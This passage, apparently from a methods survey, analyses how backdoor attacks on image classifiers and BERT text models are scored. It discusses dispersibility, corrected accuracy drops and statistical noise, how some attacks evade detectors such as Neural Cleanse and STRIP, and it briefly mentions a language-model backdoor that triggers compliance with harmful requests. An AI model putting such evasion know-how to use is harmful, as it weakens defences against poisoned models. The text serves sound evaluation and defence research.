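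When Wang and colleagues compare clustering with contrastive selection on Barlow Twins, they cite only the pseudo-target rates and conclude that contrastive selection is better. But the attacker's goal is low triggered accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 clustering produced lower triggered accuracy against three of the four self-supervised methods. On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection did better on both scores against all four.

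Two attacks can also cause about the same number of errors but distribute them differently across classes. For MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered inputs was 41.35% with clustering and 41.03% with contrastive selection, but the pseudo-target rates were 44.00% and 62.07%. By the same calculation, about 68% of the errors went to the pseudo-target class with clustering and 95% with contrastive selection.

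### Entropy within each true class

The pseudo-target rate describes only the class that receives the most wrong answers. For their dataset watermark, Li, Bai and colleagues needed to measure how predictions spread across all classes. Their measure, averaged prediction dispersibility, is calculated for each true class and then averaged.

Let $P^{(j)}_i$ be the share of triggered inputs of true class $j$ that the model assigns to class $i$. The entropy of these shares is

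$$H(P^{(j)}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P^{(j)}_i \ln P^{(j)}_i,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero if all the answers are the same and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if the model gives every class equally often. If $n_j$ of the $n$ test inputs belong to class $j$, the prediction dispersibility is

$$D_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{n_j}{n}\, H(P^{(j)}).$$

In the road-sign table, the model classified 10% of the triggered stop signs as stop signs, 70% as speed-limit signs and 20% as warning signs. The entropy of that row is 0.80. The rows for speed-limit signs and warning signs have entropies of 0.52 and 0.94, so the dispersibility, which is the average of the three, is 0.75 out of a maximum of $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

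Entropy is easier to interpret as a number of classes. An entropy of $H$ is equivalent to predictions spread evenly over $e^H$ classes, so 0.75 corresponds to about 2.1 of the three road-sign classes. The next table adds this number, which Li, Bai and colleagues do not report, to some of their results. Success is the share of all triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, for the targeted attacks, or to any wrong class, for the two watermarks.

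| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Dispersibility | Equivalent classes | ImageNet, 50 classes: success | Dispersibility | Equivalent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, visible patch | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Targeted, warped image (WaNet) | 95.5% | 0.198 | 1.2 | 78.0% | 0.712 | 2.0 |
| Targeted, correct labels (Sleeper Agent) | 70.6% | 1.008 | 2.7 | 6.0% | 1.094 | 3.0 |
| Watermark, correct labels | 89.8% | 1.264 | 3.5 | 74.0% | 2.401 | 11.0 |
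| Watermark, random labels | 92.3% | 2.255 | 9.5 | 82.0% | 2.716 | 15.1 |

With random labels on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the watermarked model's answers is close to the maximum of 2.303. With correct labels it is only 1.264, slightly higher than for Sleeper Agent, a targeted attack that often misses its target. Li, Bai and colleagues argue that a watermark that scatters the answers widely is harmless because nobody can control which wrong answer the model gives. That argument is much weaker for the correct-label version on CIFAR-10, where about two-thirds of the answers could still fall in one wrong class. That might be reliable enough for an attacker. The pseudo-target rate would show whether this happened.

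The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but one of its results indicates that it is the natural logarithm. On ImageNet, an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image had a success rate of 88% and a dispersibility of 0.3669. If 44 of 50 images went to the target class and the other six went to one other class, the entropy in natural logarithms would also be 0.3669. The match suggests that the score comes from one true class with 50 test images rather than from an average over all 50 classes. In that case, the maximum of $\ln 50$, or 3.91, is hardly attainable. Even a model that answered at random would score only about 3.3 on average, because 50 random answers give some classes several images and others none.

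Ordinary mistakes also raise dispersibility. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent sent only 6% of triggered images to its target class, yet its dispersibility was 1.094, far above that of the successful attack with a patch. The poisoned model misclassified 43% of ordinary images, so many of the scattered answers probably had nothing to do with the attack. Li, Bai and colleagues do not report dispersibility for their unpoisoned model, whose clean accuracy was 67.3%. If a model with that accuracy divided its errors on a class evenly among five wrong classes, its dispersibility would be 1.16 without any attack.

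High dispersibility can also conflict with a high success rate, as Li, Bai and colleagues point out in their appendix. A model with ten classes reaches maximum dispersibility only if it gives the correct class a tenth of the time. If it is always wrong, only nine classes remain, so its dispersibility cannot exceed $\ln 9$, or 2.197. The appendix shows the conflict clearly for the watermark with correct labels. With one size of trigger, the model misclassified 98.0% of triggered images, but the spread of its answers was equivalent to only three classes. With a trigger half that size, it misclassified 75.6%, and the spread was equivalent to six classes. An owner who wants to recognise stolen data would prefer the larger trigger, while one who worries about misuse might accept the smaller trigger's lower success rate.

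The published dispersibility for one very small trigger, 0.7065, also supports the earlier suspicion that its two success rates, 4.38% and 15.00%, are in the wrong columns. Dispersibility can reach 0.75 if the model misclassifies 15.00% of all triggered images, but only 0.28 if it misclassifies 4.38%.

### An untargeted attack that chose its own target

A backdoor's errors can concentrate in a few classes even when its designer did not intend them to. *CUBA* reports a test of an earlier attack by Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), which changes the loss function so that training pushes triggered images away from their true class. The model assigned 890 of 1,000 triggered images from class 1 to class 6, 97 to class 0, and 8 to the correct class.

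*CUBA* explains this as a shortcut, since the altered loss rewards any wrong answer and the network can satisfy it by predicting the nearest wrong class. Li, Bai and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that an untargeted loss might not disperse the answers, because a targeted attack also does well on that loss whenever its target is a wrong class.

*CUBA* concludes from this result that the earlier attack has become a targeted one, but 1,000 images of one class are too little evidence for that. The pseudo-target rate would be close to 90% if the model sent most triggered images of every class to class 6, but it could be as low as about 10% if the model sent each class to a different neighbour. The second pattern is quite plausible under the paper's own explanation that the network picks the nearest wrong class, since different classes have different neighbours.

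In *CUBA*, the attacker controls the whole training process and changes the loss in two ways to avoid the shortcut. The training target for a triggered image gives equal weight to every class except the true one. The attacker also rescales the network's raw class scores to a fixed length before calculating the loss, so the network cannot lower the loss by becoming ever more confident in one answer. A second network, trained at the same time, makes a faint trigger for each image. The attacker can allow errors in any wrong class or restrict them to a few, such as five or two.

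The full-range version almost always caused an error. Its success rate was 99.79% on CIFAR-10 and 98.84% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned model's. To measure how evenly the errors spread, *CUBA* defines a dispersibility score of its own,

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of successful attacks that end in class $j$, and $K$ is the number of permitted target classes. The square root is the standard deviation of the shares. If every class has the same share, the standard deviation is zero and the score is 1, or 100%.

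### A score with a moving minimum

A reader might expect a score of this kind to run from 0 to 1. However, when all the errors fall in one class, the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{K-1}/K$, so the lowest possible score is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{K-1}}{K}.$$

*CUBA* notes that the minimum score with ten classes is 0.70, so the earlier attack's score of 0.7325 is very low. With 100 classes the minimum is about 0.90, which an attack would score even if it sent every image to the same class.

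Scores for datasets with different numbers of classes are comparable only after rescaling. Subtracting the minimum score, $S_{\min}$, and dividing by $1 - S_{\min}$ gives 0 when all the errors fall in one class and 1 when they spread evenly.

| Images | Classes | Published score | Minimum | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 90.74% | 70.0% | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.70% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
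| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 97.06% | 90.1% | 0.70 |
| German road signs | 43 | 98.52% | 84.9% | 0.90 |

After rescaling, the scores suggest that the attack disperses errors better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, the reverse of the published order. The published CIFAR-100 score of 97.06% can mislead because a model that predicted only 10 of the 100 classes, each equally often, would score 97.0%.

Rescaling also reveals a difference between versions of the attack. On CIFAR-100, the published score was 97.06% for the full range, 97.59% for five target classes and 97.61% for two, so the errors look almost equally dispersed in all three. The minimum score is 0.60 with five classes and 0.50 with two. If the narrow versions were scored over five and two classes, as the paper's definition implies, the rescaled values are 0.70, 0.94 and 0.95, in the same order. That would mean the attack spreads its errors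 very evenly over a few classes but much less evenly over a hundred.

### Dispersed answers that are easy to predict

Even after rescaling, *CUBA*'s score is ambiguous because its formula does not include the true class. An evaluator could apply it to each true class separately or to all the triggered inputs together. *CUBA* applied it to the images of a single class for the earlier attack, but does not specify what it did for the main results. The choice greatly changes the scores of some of the ideal attacks on ten classes. In the table, the first score pools all the true classes, while prediction dispersibility treats each one separately.

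| What the model does with a triggered input | *CUBA*'s score, pooled | Prediction dispersibility |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same class | 0.70 | 0 |
| Picks one of the ten classes at random | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Gives the class after the true one | 1.00 | 0 |
| Picks one of the nine wrong classes at random | 1.00 | 2.20 |

The next-class attack gets a perfect pooled score for dispersion, because every class receives a tenth of the answers. But its prediction dispersibility is zero, because the model gives the same wrong answer for every image in a true class, such as every cat.

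The same comparison can be made with entropy alone. The entropy of the pooled answers is always at least as large as prediction dispersibility, and the difference measures how much the answer still depends on the true class. For the next-class attack, the pooled entropy is 2.30 and the dispersibility is 0, so the true class explains all the variation in the answers. In the road-sign table, the values are 0.78 and 0.75, so the true class explains very little of it.

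Prediction dispersibility also misses a distinction, because it is zero both for an attack that sends everything to one class and for one that sends each class to its own wrong class. Triggered accuracy is 10% for the first attack and 0% for the second, so the two metrics together distinguish all four ideal attacks. With 100 classes, however, the two triggered accuracies would be only one point apart, while the pseudo-target rates would differ much more, at 100% and 1%.

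Gu and colleagues used the next-class attack's label shift on handwritten digits. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks with different numbers of target classes on CIFAR-10. Each attack uses a single trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, on 5% of the training images. With ten targets, the attacker maps each class to the next one. With fewer, the attacker divides the classes into groups at random and gives each group its own target.

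| Number of target classes | Success rate, 5% of images poisoned | Success rate, 0.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 43.8% |

An attack with several targets is harder to learn than one with a single target because the network must recognise the true class, or at least its group, before it can give the assigned wrong answer. The difference grows when there are few poisoned images. Wang, Tian and colleagues made the task easier by grouping similar classes and giving each group a target that looks very different. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ten-target attack's success rate by 5.8 points on average across the poison rates they tried.

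The pseudo-target rate alone can be badly misleading for these attacks. If 86.7% of triggered images go to the next class, triggered accuracy is at most 13.3%. But if that share is similar for every class and the remaining errors are scattered, the pseudo-target rate is only about 10%. In the no-label study by Wang, Ma and colleagues, poisoning random images for SimCLR gave a higher rate, 14.93%, even though the model still classified 68.54% of triggered images correctly.

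### What a detector can use

The pattern of errors also affects whether a defender can find the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusual. This works best if the model assigns all triggered images to one class. Wang, Tian and colleagues applied it to their models and measured how often the attack still succeeded afterwards. With one target class, the success rate fell from 97.4% to 6.0%. With two it stayed at about 90%, and with ten it barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.4%.

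The next-class attack escaped Neural Cleanse, although its prediction dispersibility would be close to zero if it worked perfectly. It was enough that the predicted class varied from one true class to another, without any randomness within each class. A pooled score can therefore help show whether an attack has a single target for a detector to find, but judging how far an attacker can control the answer requires the score within each true class.

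Another detector, STRIP, overlays other images on a suspicious input and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. With an ordinary targeted backdoor it does, because the trigger dominates the rest of the picture. STRIP therefore treats low entropy in the predictions as the warning sign. In Li, Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the average entropy was 0.0093 for the targeted patch, 1.20 for the watermark with correct labels and 1.54 for the one with random labels, so STRIP would miss both watermarks.

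*CUBA* reports that its attack also evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP. It attributes the Neural Cleanse result to triggers that are hard to reconstruct, so the spread of the attack's errors may not be the reason.

Some defences still work against attacks whose errors scatter. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, and can be applied without knowing which class the attacker chose. In Wang, Tian and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of the next-class attack to 5.8% on average. It was much less effective against random groups with two or five targets, which kept average success rates of 79.3% and 71.5%. The number of target classes alone therefore does not predict how well an attack will survive.

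## Separating the backdoor from the damage the trigger does by itself

A trigger can make a model fail even without a backdoor. A sticker on a speed-limit sign may cover a digit, and a pattern blended into a photograph changes the pixels the model relies on. A model trained on clean data would also make extra mistakes, as the clean road-sign network did with the yellow square.

The damage a trigger does by itself inflates untargeted scores most, because they count any error as a success. Saha and colleagues tested clean models, trained with five self-supervised methods, on ImageNet-100 test images carrying the patches from their targeted attack. With a probe trained on 10% of the labels, the patches lowered the clean models' accuracy by 4.5 to 6.5 points on average. But the average number of images wrongly assigned to the attacker's class changed by fewer than nine out of 4,950. An evaluator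 who counts every error therefore has to account for the patch's effect on clean models, which is almost negligible when only errors into the attacker's class are counted.

### Subtracting the clean model's drop

The remedy is to test a clean model in the same way. The evaluator trains a second model by the same recipe on unaltered data, then puts the same trigger on the same test inputs. Let $A_{0,\text{trig}}$ be the clean model's accuracy on triggered inputs and $A_{p,\text{trig}}$ the poisoned model's. The corrected drop is

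$$D_{\text{corr}} = (A_p - A_{p,\text{trig}}) - (A_0 - A_{0,\text{trig}}).$$

The first bracket is the poisoned model's accuracy drop under the trigger, and the second is the clean model's. The poisoned model has the same scores in both invented cases below.

| | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
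| Small sticker | 90% | 80% | 88% | 50% | 38 − 10 = 28 |
| Large sticker | 90% | 55% | 88% | 50% | 38 − 35 = 3 |

Most of the 38-point drop comes from the poisoning when the sticker is small, but a clean model would have lost nearly as much with the large sticker. A reader can't distinguish these cases using only the poisoned model's scores.

Gu and colleagues published all four accuracies for their road signs. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 85.1 points and that of the network trained on clean data by 8.0, so the corrected drop is 77.1 points.

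The corrected drop can also reveal damage that a targeted score misses. The next table shows the corrected drop for Saha and colleagues' targeted attack, averaged over ten target classes, with the probe trained on 10% of the labels. MSF is related to BYOL. Jigsaw trains an encoder to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and RotNet trains one to predict how far an image has been rotated. The last two columns show how many triggered images each model wrongly assigned to the attacker's class.

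| Method | Clean model's drop | Backdoored model's drop | Corrected drop | False positives, clean | False positives, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 605.9 |
| BYOL | 6.5 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 1,872.2 |
| MSF | 4.5 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 14.2 | 1,491.4 |
| Jigsaw | 4.8 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| RotNet | 5.5 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 35.4 | 31.5 |

Saha and colleagues judge the attack by its false positives and conclude that it works poorly on Jigsaw and RotNet. The corrected drop supports this conclusion for Jigsaw. For RotNet, the patch lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 8.5 points more than the clean model's, although no more images were classified as the attacker's class. The RotNet attack therefore failed to target that class but seems to have done some untargeted damage.

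### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction treats the sticker's damage and the backdoor's damage as additive, but in practice they overlap. If a sticker makes a clean model fail on 10 images in every 100, and a backdoor makes the poisoned model fail on all 100, either cause would have been enough for those 10 failures, but the formula attributes them to the sticker. On the road signs, the backdoor was so reliable that it would probably have caused nearly the whole 85.1-point drop even if the square had been harmless to a clean model. The 77.1 points measure what the poisoning added to the square's effect.

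Because of the overlap, the corrected drop can't be large when the trigger is very destructive by itself. If a sticker lowers the clean model's accuracy from 90% to 20%, a poisoned model with 88% accuracy on clean inputs can have a corrected drop of at most 18 points, even if it gets every input with the sticker wrong. In such cases, a small corrected drop is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

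The formula also assumes that, apart from the backdoor, both models are equally sensitive to the sticker. But the sticker appeared many times in the poisoned model's training, so it may do less damage by itself to that model than to the clean one. If so, the corrected drop understates the backdoor's effect. Testing both models with an unrelated patch of the same size can reveal other differences in sensitivity. If the unrelated patch hurts the poisoned model more, that model is probably more fragile in general.

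Finally, the evaluator must test both models in the same way. If the trigger goes in a random place on each image, as it did in Saha and colleagues' tests, the evaluator should use the same places for both models. With a self-supervised encoder, the evaluator should also train both probes on the same labelled images.

### Random poison is not a clean model

In the no-label experiments by Wang and colleagues, the baseline of randomly chosen poison images is the closest thing to a control. The table shows each model's accuracy drop under the trigger, calculated from their results, for the usual patch and the blended Hello Kitty picture.

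| Images and trigger | Method | Random | Clustering | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | SimCLR | 18.36 | 75.95 | 66.84 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | MoCo v2 | 8.37 | 46.28 | 46.62 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | BYOL | 4.91 | 42.22 | 35.27 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | Barlow Twins | 10.05 | 45.84 | 42.58 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | SimCLR | 38.81 | 56.00 | 55.72 |
| ImageNet-100, patch | SimCLR | 3.42 | 27.42 | 42.14 |
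| ImageNet-100, patch | MoCo v2 | 2.84 | 11.86 | 31.96 |
| ImageNet-100, patch | BYOL | 14.08 | 15.46 | 44.32 |
| ImageNet-100, patch | Barlow Twins | 2.92 | 14.40 | 46.92 |

With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, poisoning images chosen by clustering causes a much larger drop than poisoning images chosen at random, by 57.6 points for SimCLR. With the blended trigger, the difference is only 17.2 points, because poisoning random images already causes a drop of 38.81 points, more than two-thirds of the total.

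Against BYOL on ImageNet-100, choosing images by clustering rather than at random added only 1.4 points to the drop. However, it raised the pseudo-target rate from 6.51% to 23.65%, which means about 850 more images were classified as the pseudo-target class. The choice of images therefore mattered much more for causing one particular kind of mistake than for causing mistakes in general.

The random baseline measures what is gained by choosing which images to poison. It cannot replace the clean model in the formula because poisoning random images can also plant a backdoor. Saha and colleagues' untargeted attack on MoCo v2 also poisoned random images, and its results for individual triggers show this effect.

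| Trigger | Clean model's drop | Poisoned model's drop | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 10 | 3.88 | 18.42 | 14.54 |
| No. 12 | 3.92 | 4.00 | 0.08 |
| No. 14 | 3.70 | 6.88 | 3.18 |
| No. 16 | 3.34 | 4.00 | 0.66 |
| No. 18 | 3.70 | 5.34 | 1.64 |

All five patches did about the same damage to the clean model. An evaluator who used the randomly poisoned model as the control for trigger 10 would attribute 18.42 points to the patch, which alone accounts for 3.88. The average corrected drop is 4.0 points. Saha and colleagues report a loss of almost 5 points because they compare the two models' triggered accuracies directly, so their figure includes 0.9 points of clean accuracy lost to the poisoning.

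Wang and colleagues include no row for a clean model in their results tables. They do plot a clean CIFAR-10 model's representations of 100 triggered images, and they say that both this model and a randomly poisoned one map such images to random classes. That cannot be literally true of the randomly poisoned models, which classified at least 68% of images with the patch correctly. The plot doesn't show the clean model's accuracy, so the corrected drop for these attacks is unknown.

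The corrected drop is very uncertain for the blended trigger. For clustering, it is the full 56 points if a clean model would lose no accuracy, but only about 17 if a clean model would lose as much as the randomly poisoned one. A clean encoder could well lose accuracy, because the blended picture alters the whole image. The 3-by-3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, although an encoder might still react strongly to an unfamiliar pattern.

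Wang and colleagues' tests against PatchSearch give a rough idea of what the patch does by itself on ImageNet-100. PatchSearch is a defence that finds training images with a suspicious patch and removes them before the encoder is trained again. After this retraining, the patch lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for clustering and by 5.5 for both contrastive selection and an attacker who knew the labels. If the defence removed nearly all the poison, these models are close to clean, and the patch alone lowers accuracy by about 5 points. Their clean accuracy suggests that they are SimCLR models. If so, the drop for SimCLR, corrected for the patch's own effect, would be roughly 37 points for contrastive selection and 22 for clustering.

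Saha and colleagues' clean models provide a second comparison, though with different patches and training. Their clean MoCo v2 model lost 4.7 points, more than the 2.84 that Wang and colleagues' randomly poisoned one lost. Their clean BYOL model lost 6.5 points, less than half the 14.08 that the randomly poisoned one lost, so random poison probably planted some sort of backdoor in BYOL. The pseudo-target rate also supports this, since it was 6.51% for BYOL but close to 1% for the other three methods.

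### A clean model's success rate on text

Text triggers can be far more disruptive than a small patch. Some attacks rewrite a whole sentence and use its new style or grammar as the trigger. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of these attacks' success came from a backdoor. The attacks are targeted, so an attack succeeds when the model gives a rewritten text the attacker's label.

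They trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then tested both on the same triggered texts. They define the attack success rate difference (ASRD) as

$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)|,$$

where $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one and $T_p$ the set of triggered test texts. These are some of their results for BERT.

| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
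|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Sentiment of film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 |
| Sentence structure | Sentiment of film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Poetic style | Sentiment of film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | News topics | 82.27% | 95.64% | 13.37 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |

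By the usual success rate, all six attacks look strong. But the poetic rewriting worked almost as well on a hate-speech classifier with no backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues left this dataset out of their tests of defences because there was so little backdoor to defend against. (The differences here come from subtracting the two success rates. The paper's own list of differences for the style attack repeats the figures for Biblical style under all four styles.)

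They suggest two reasons for the clean models' high rates. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and their test classed 21.1% of the poetic film reviews as such text. Rewriting can also change a review's meaning. One rewritten review reads "this is the great work of polanski", and the attacker's label for it is "positive". A model that gives this label is right, but the success rate counts its answer as a successful attack.

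An untargeted score would have the same problem. It compares the model's answer with the original text's label, so if rewriting the text changes its meaning, a correct answer would count as an error. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change what the sign means, but rewriting a sentence can change its meaning, so the evaluator has to check that the original label still applies.

ASRD has the same ceiling as the corrected drop. On poetic film reviews, the clean model already gave the attacker's label 79.45% of the time, so poisoning could add at most 20.55 points. It added 13.90, or about 68% of what was possible. For hate speech it added 13% of what was possible. Both differences are small, but poisoning contributed much less to the second attack. The absolute value in the formula is also unhelpful, because it gives a positive score to an attack that made the trigger less effective. Plain subtraction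 would give a negative score.

For an untargeted attack, where every wrong answer counts as a success, the same subtraction gives $A_{0,\text{trig}} - A_{p,\text{trig}}$. In the small-sticker example this is 30 points, while the corrected drop is 28. The extra two points are the clean accuracy lost to poisoning.

### Some classes are easily confused anyway

Dey and Islam call a clean model's success rate the "clean-label floor". They trained networks on the correct labels and measured the share of triggered images from one class that the networks classified as another. The share was 0.001 for trucks classified as deer and 0.061 for dogs classified as cats, or one truck and 61 dogs out of 1,000 test images per class.

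They point out that success rates for different pairs are not comparable without this floor. Suppose a defended model still sends 7% of triggered images to the attacker's class. For dogs and cats, a clean model's rate is within one percentage point of that, but for trucks and deer, nearly all of that 7% would be left over from the attack.

The floor includes ordinary confusion as well as any effect of the trigger. Separating the two would require the clean model's rate on the same dogs without the trigger. An untargeted floor is much higher because it includes confusion with every class. Dey and Islam's network, trained on correct labels, had a clean accuracy of 92.57%, so its all-input success rate would be 7.4% even with a trigger that had no effect.

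Another control is to test the poisoned model without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports how often poisoned language models produce the attacker's output on prompts that lack the trigger. In one experiment, where the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the rate was 0.89 with the trigger and 0.18 without it. The paper attributes the 0.18 to the model's own tendency to comply. This control accounts for behaviour that appears without the trigger, but it cannot show whether the trigger would also affect a clean model.

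### Triggers designed to fool any model

Some attackers optimise the trigger to push inputs towards a chosen class. Such a trigger can fool even a clean model, much as an adversarial example does (an input altered to exploit weaknesses the model already has). *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) therefore compares how triggers designed with a separate network affect a clean image classifier and one trained on data with 1% poison.

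| Network used to design the trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% | 40.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% | 40.26 |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% | 21.00 |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% | 35.46 |

The classifier under attack is also a PreResNet18. Triggers designed on the same type of network gave one of the two highest success rates, but the poison contributed least in that case because those triggers already fooled the clean model three-quarters of the time. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) adjusts for the trigger's effect on a clean model in one of the attacks it tests, normalising the attack's success rate by that of an uninfected model.

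*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) also tests clean and backdoored models on the same triggered images. The attacker edits the trained model's parameters instead of poisoning its data, then optimises a trigger to match the edit. The edit strengthens a direction that the model already uses to tell two classes apart, so the trigger should also have some effect on clean models.

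The damage the trigger did by itself varied greatly. With a vision transformer, the trigger made the clean model mistake one type of blood cell for another 0% of the time, compared with 89% for the backdoored model. For cars mistaken for trucks, the rates were 91% for the clean model and 95% for the backdoored one, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The clean model's rate was above 50% in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and class pair. Without the clean model's rates, both the 89% and the 95% would look like the result of a strong backdoor.

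### When the victim is harmed either way

The uncorrected triggered accuracy is the figure that matters for deciding whether a particular model is safe to use. A car that misses a stop sign is equally dangerous whether the sticker activated a backdoor or just hid the lettering, so subtracting the clean model's drop in accuracy would make the car look safer than it is.

The right fix depends on what causes the drop in accuracy. Retraining on clean data removes a backdoor but does not stop a large sticker from hiding a sign. In the large-sticker example, retraining would raise triggered accuracy only from 50% to 55%, so the owner would do better to train the model on partly covered signs. A defence that only removes the backdoor should likewise restore triggered accuracy to about the clean model's level on triggered inputs, not its level on ordinary ones. The 5-point drop that remained after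 PatchSearch may therefore not be a failure of the defence.

An attacker who can fool a clean model 91% of the time with a well-designed trigger has little reason to tamper with the model for another four percentage points.

Each figure therefore answers a different question. The values below are for the small sticker.

| Question | Figure to use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How often is this model wrong when the sticker is present? | Error rate on triggered inputs | 50% |
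| How much accuracy does the sticker cost this model? | Poisoned model's drop | 38 points |
| How much better would a clean model do with the sticker present? | Difference in triggered accuracy | 30 points |
| How much more harmful did poisoning make the sticker? | Corrected drop | 28 points |
| Did it matter which images the attacker poisoned? | Difference from random poison | Needs a third model |

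Shen, Jiang and colleagues argue for a similar rule in published claims. Researchers who present an attack as a backdoor should report the difference in success rate between the backdoored model and a clean one. If they present it as an adversarial attack, they can report the full success rate, but should compare it with that of the best adversarial attacks, which need no access to the training data.

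## How far the scores move with the run, the sample and the victim's training

The corrected drop combines four accuracies, and each would change slightly with different test images or another training run. This variation alone can produce a small score or a small gap between two scores.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model might meet. If a model would classify a share $A$ of all such inputs correctly, its accuracy on $n$ randomly drawn test inputs varies around $A$ with a standard error of

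$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of test sets would give an accuracy within two standard errors of $A$. The standard error shrinks slowly as the test set grows. Scores for single classes are much less certain than scores for a whole dataset because they are based on fewer test examples.

| Test set | Score | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 10,000 | 0.34 points |
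| One class of CIFAR-10 | 87% | 1,000 | 1.06 points |
| ImageNet-100 | 62% | 5,000 | 0.69 points |
| One class of ImageNet | 30% | 50 | 6.5 points |

If two models with accuracies near 87% are each tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of 0.48 points, so it must be almost a full point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues report clean accuracies for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 of 86.90% with random poison, 86.97% with clustering and 86.43% with contrastive selection. By this standard, chance could explain all the gaps between these accuracies.

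The corrected drop is even less certain because it combines four accuracies. In Saha and colleagues' untargeted attack, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the corrected drop has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the four accuracies vary independently. The corrected drops of 0.08, 0.66 and 1.64 points for three of their triggers could therefore be due to chance, but the drop of 14.54 points for another trigger could not.

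### Comparing two models on the same images

Wang and colleagues' three models all classified the same test images, which allows a sharper comparison. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, are no help in deciding which model is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The accuracy gap is $(b-c)/n$, and if the models are equally good, its standard error is about

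$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

This is the arithmetic of coin flips. Between equally good models, each of these images is as likely to favour one as the other.

The gap between clustering and contrastive selection is 0.54 points, or 54 images. The table shows two invented sets of counts that would each produce this gap.

| | Both right | Only clustering right | Only contrastive right | Both wrong | Standard error of the gap |
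|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mistakes | 8,400 | 297 | 243 | 1,060 | 0.23 points |
| Different mistakes | 8,100 | 597 | 543 | 760 | 0.34 points |

The gap is 2.3 standard errors in the first case, which chance would rarely produce, and 1.6 in the second, which is weak evidence of a real difference. We can't tell from the accuracies alone which case applies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier work in which two separately trained networks disagreed on about as many test images as each got wrong. That would be about 1,300 images here, which makes the second case more likely.

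If two models disagree on 1,300 images, the gap between their scores may need to reach about 0.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. If they disagree on only 400, a gap of 0.4 points would be enough. The gap between 86.90% and 86.97% is seven images, so it could count as a difference only if the two models made almost identical mistakes.

### Training the same model again

A paired test compares two finished models. It cannot show that one attack generally lowers clean accuracy more than another, because the same recipe produces a different model each time. Training uses random starting parameters, a random image order and random image alterations, all of which depend on a number called the seed. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports training one network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%, so the seed alone can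 produce a gap as large as the one between clustering and contrastive selection.

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. He split the test set in half to find out whether some networks were really better. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. He estimates that accuracy on new images of the same kind varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

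An attacker who retrains until clean accuracy looks good would gain almost nothing on new images. A difference of a few tenths of a point between single runs is poor evidence that one attack is stealthier than another. Several runs of each attack could provide that evidence.

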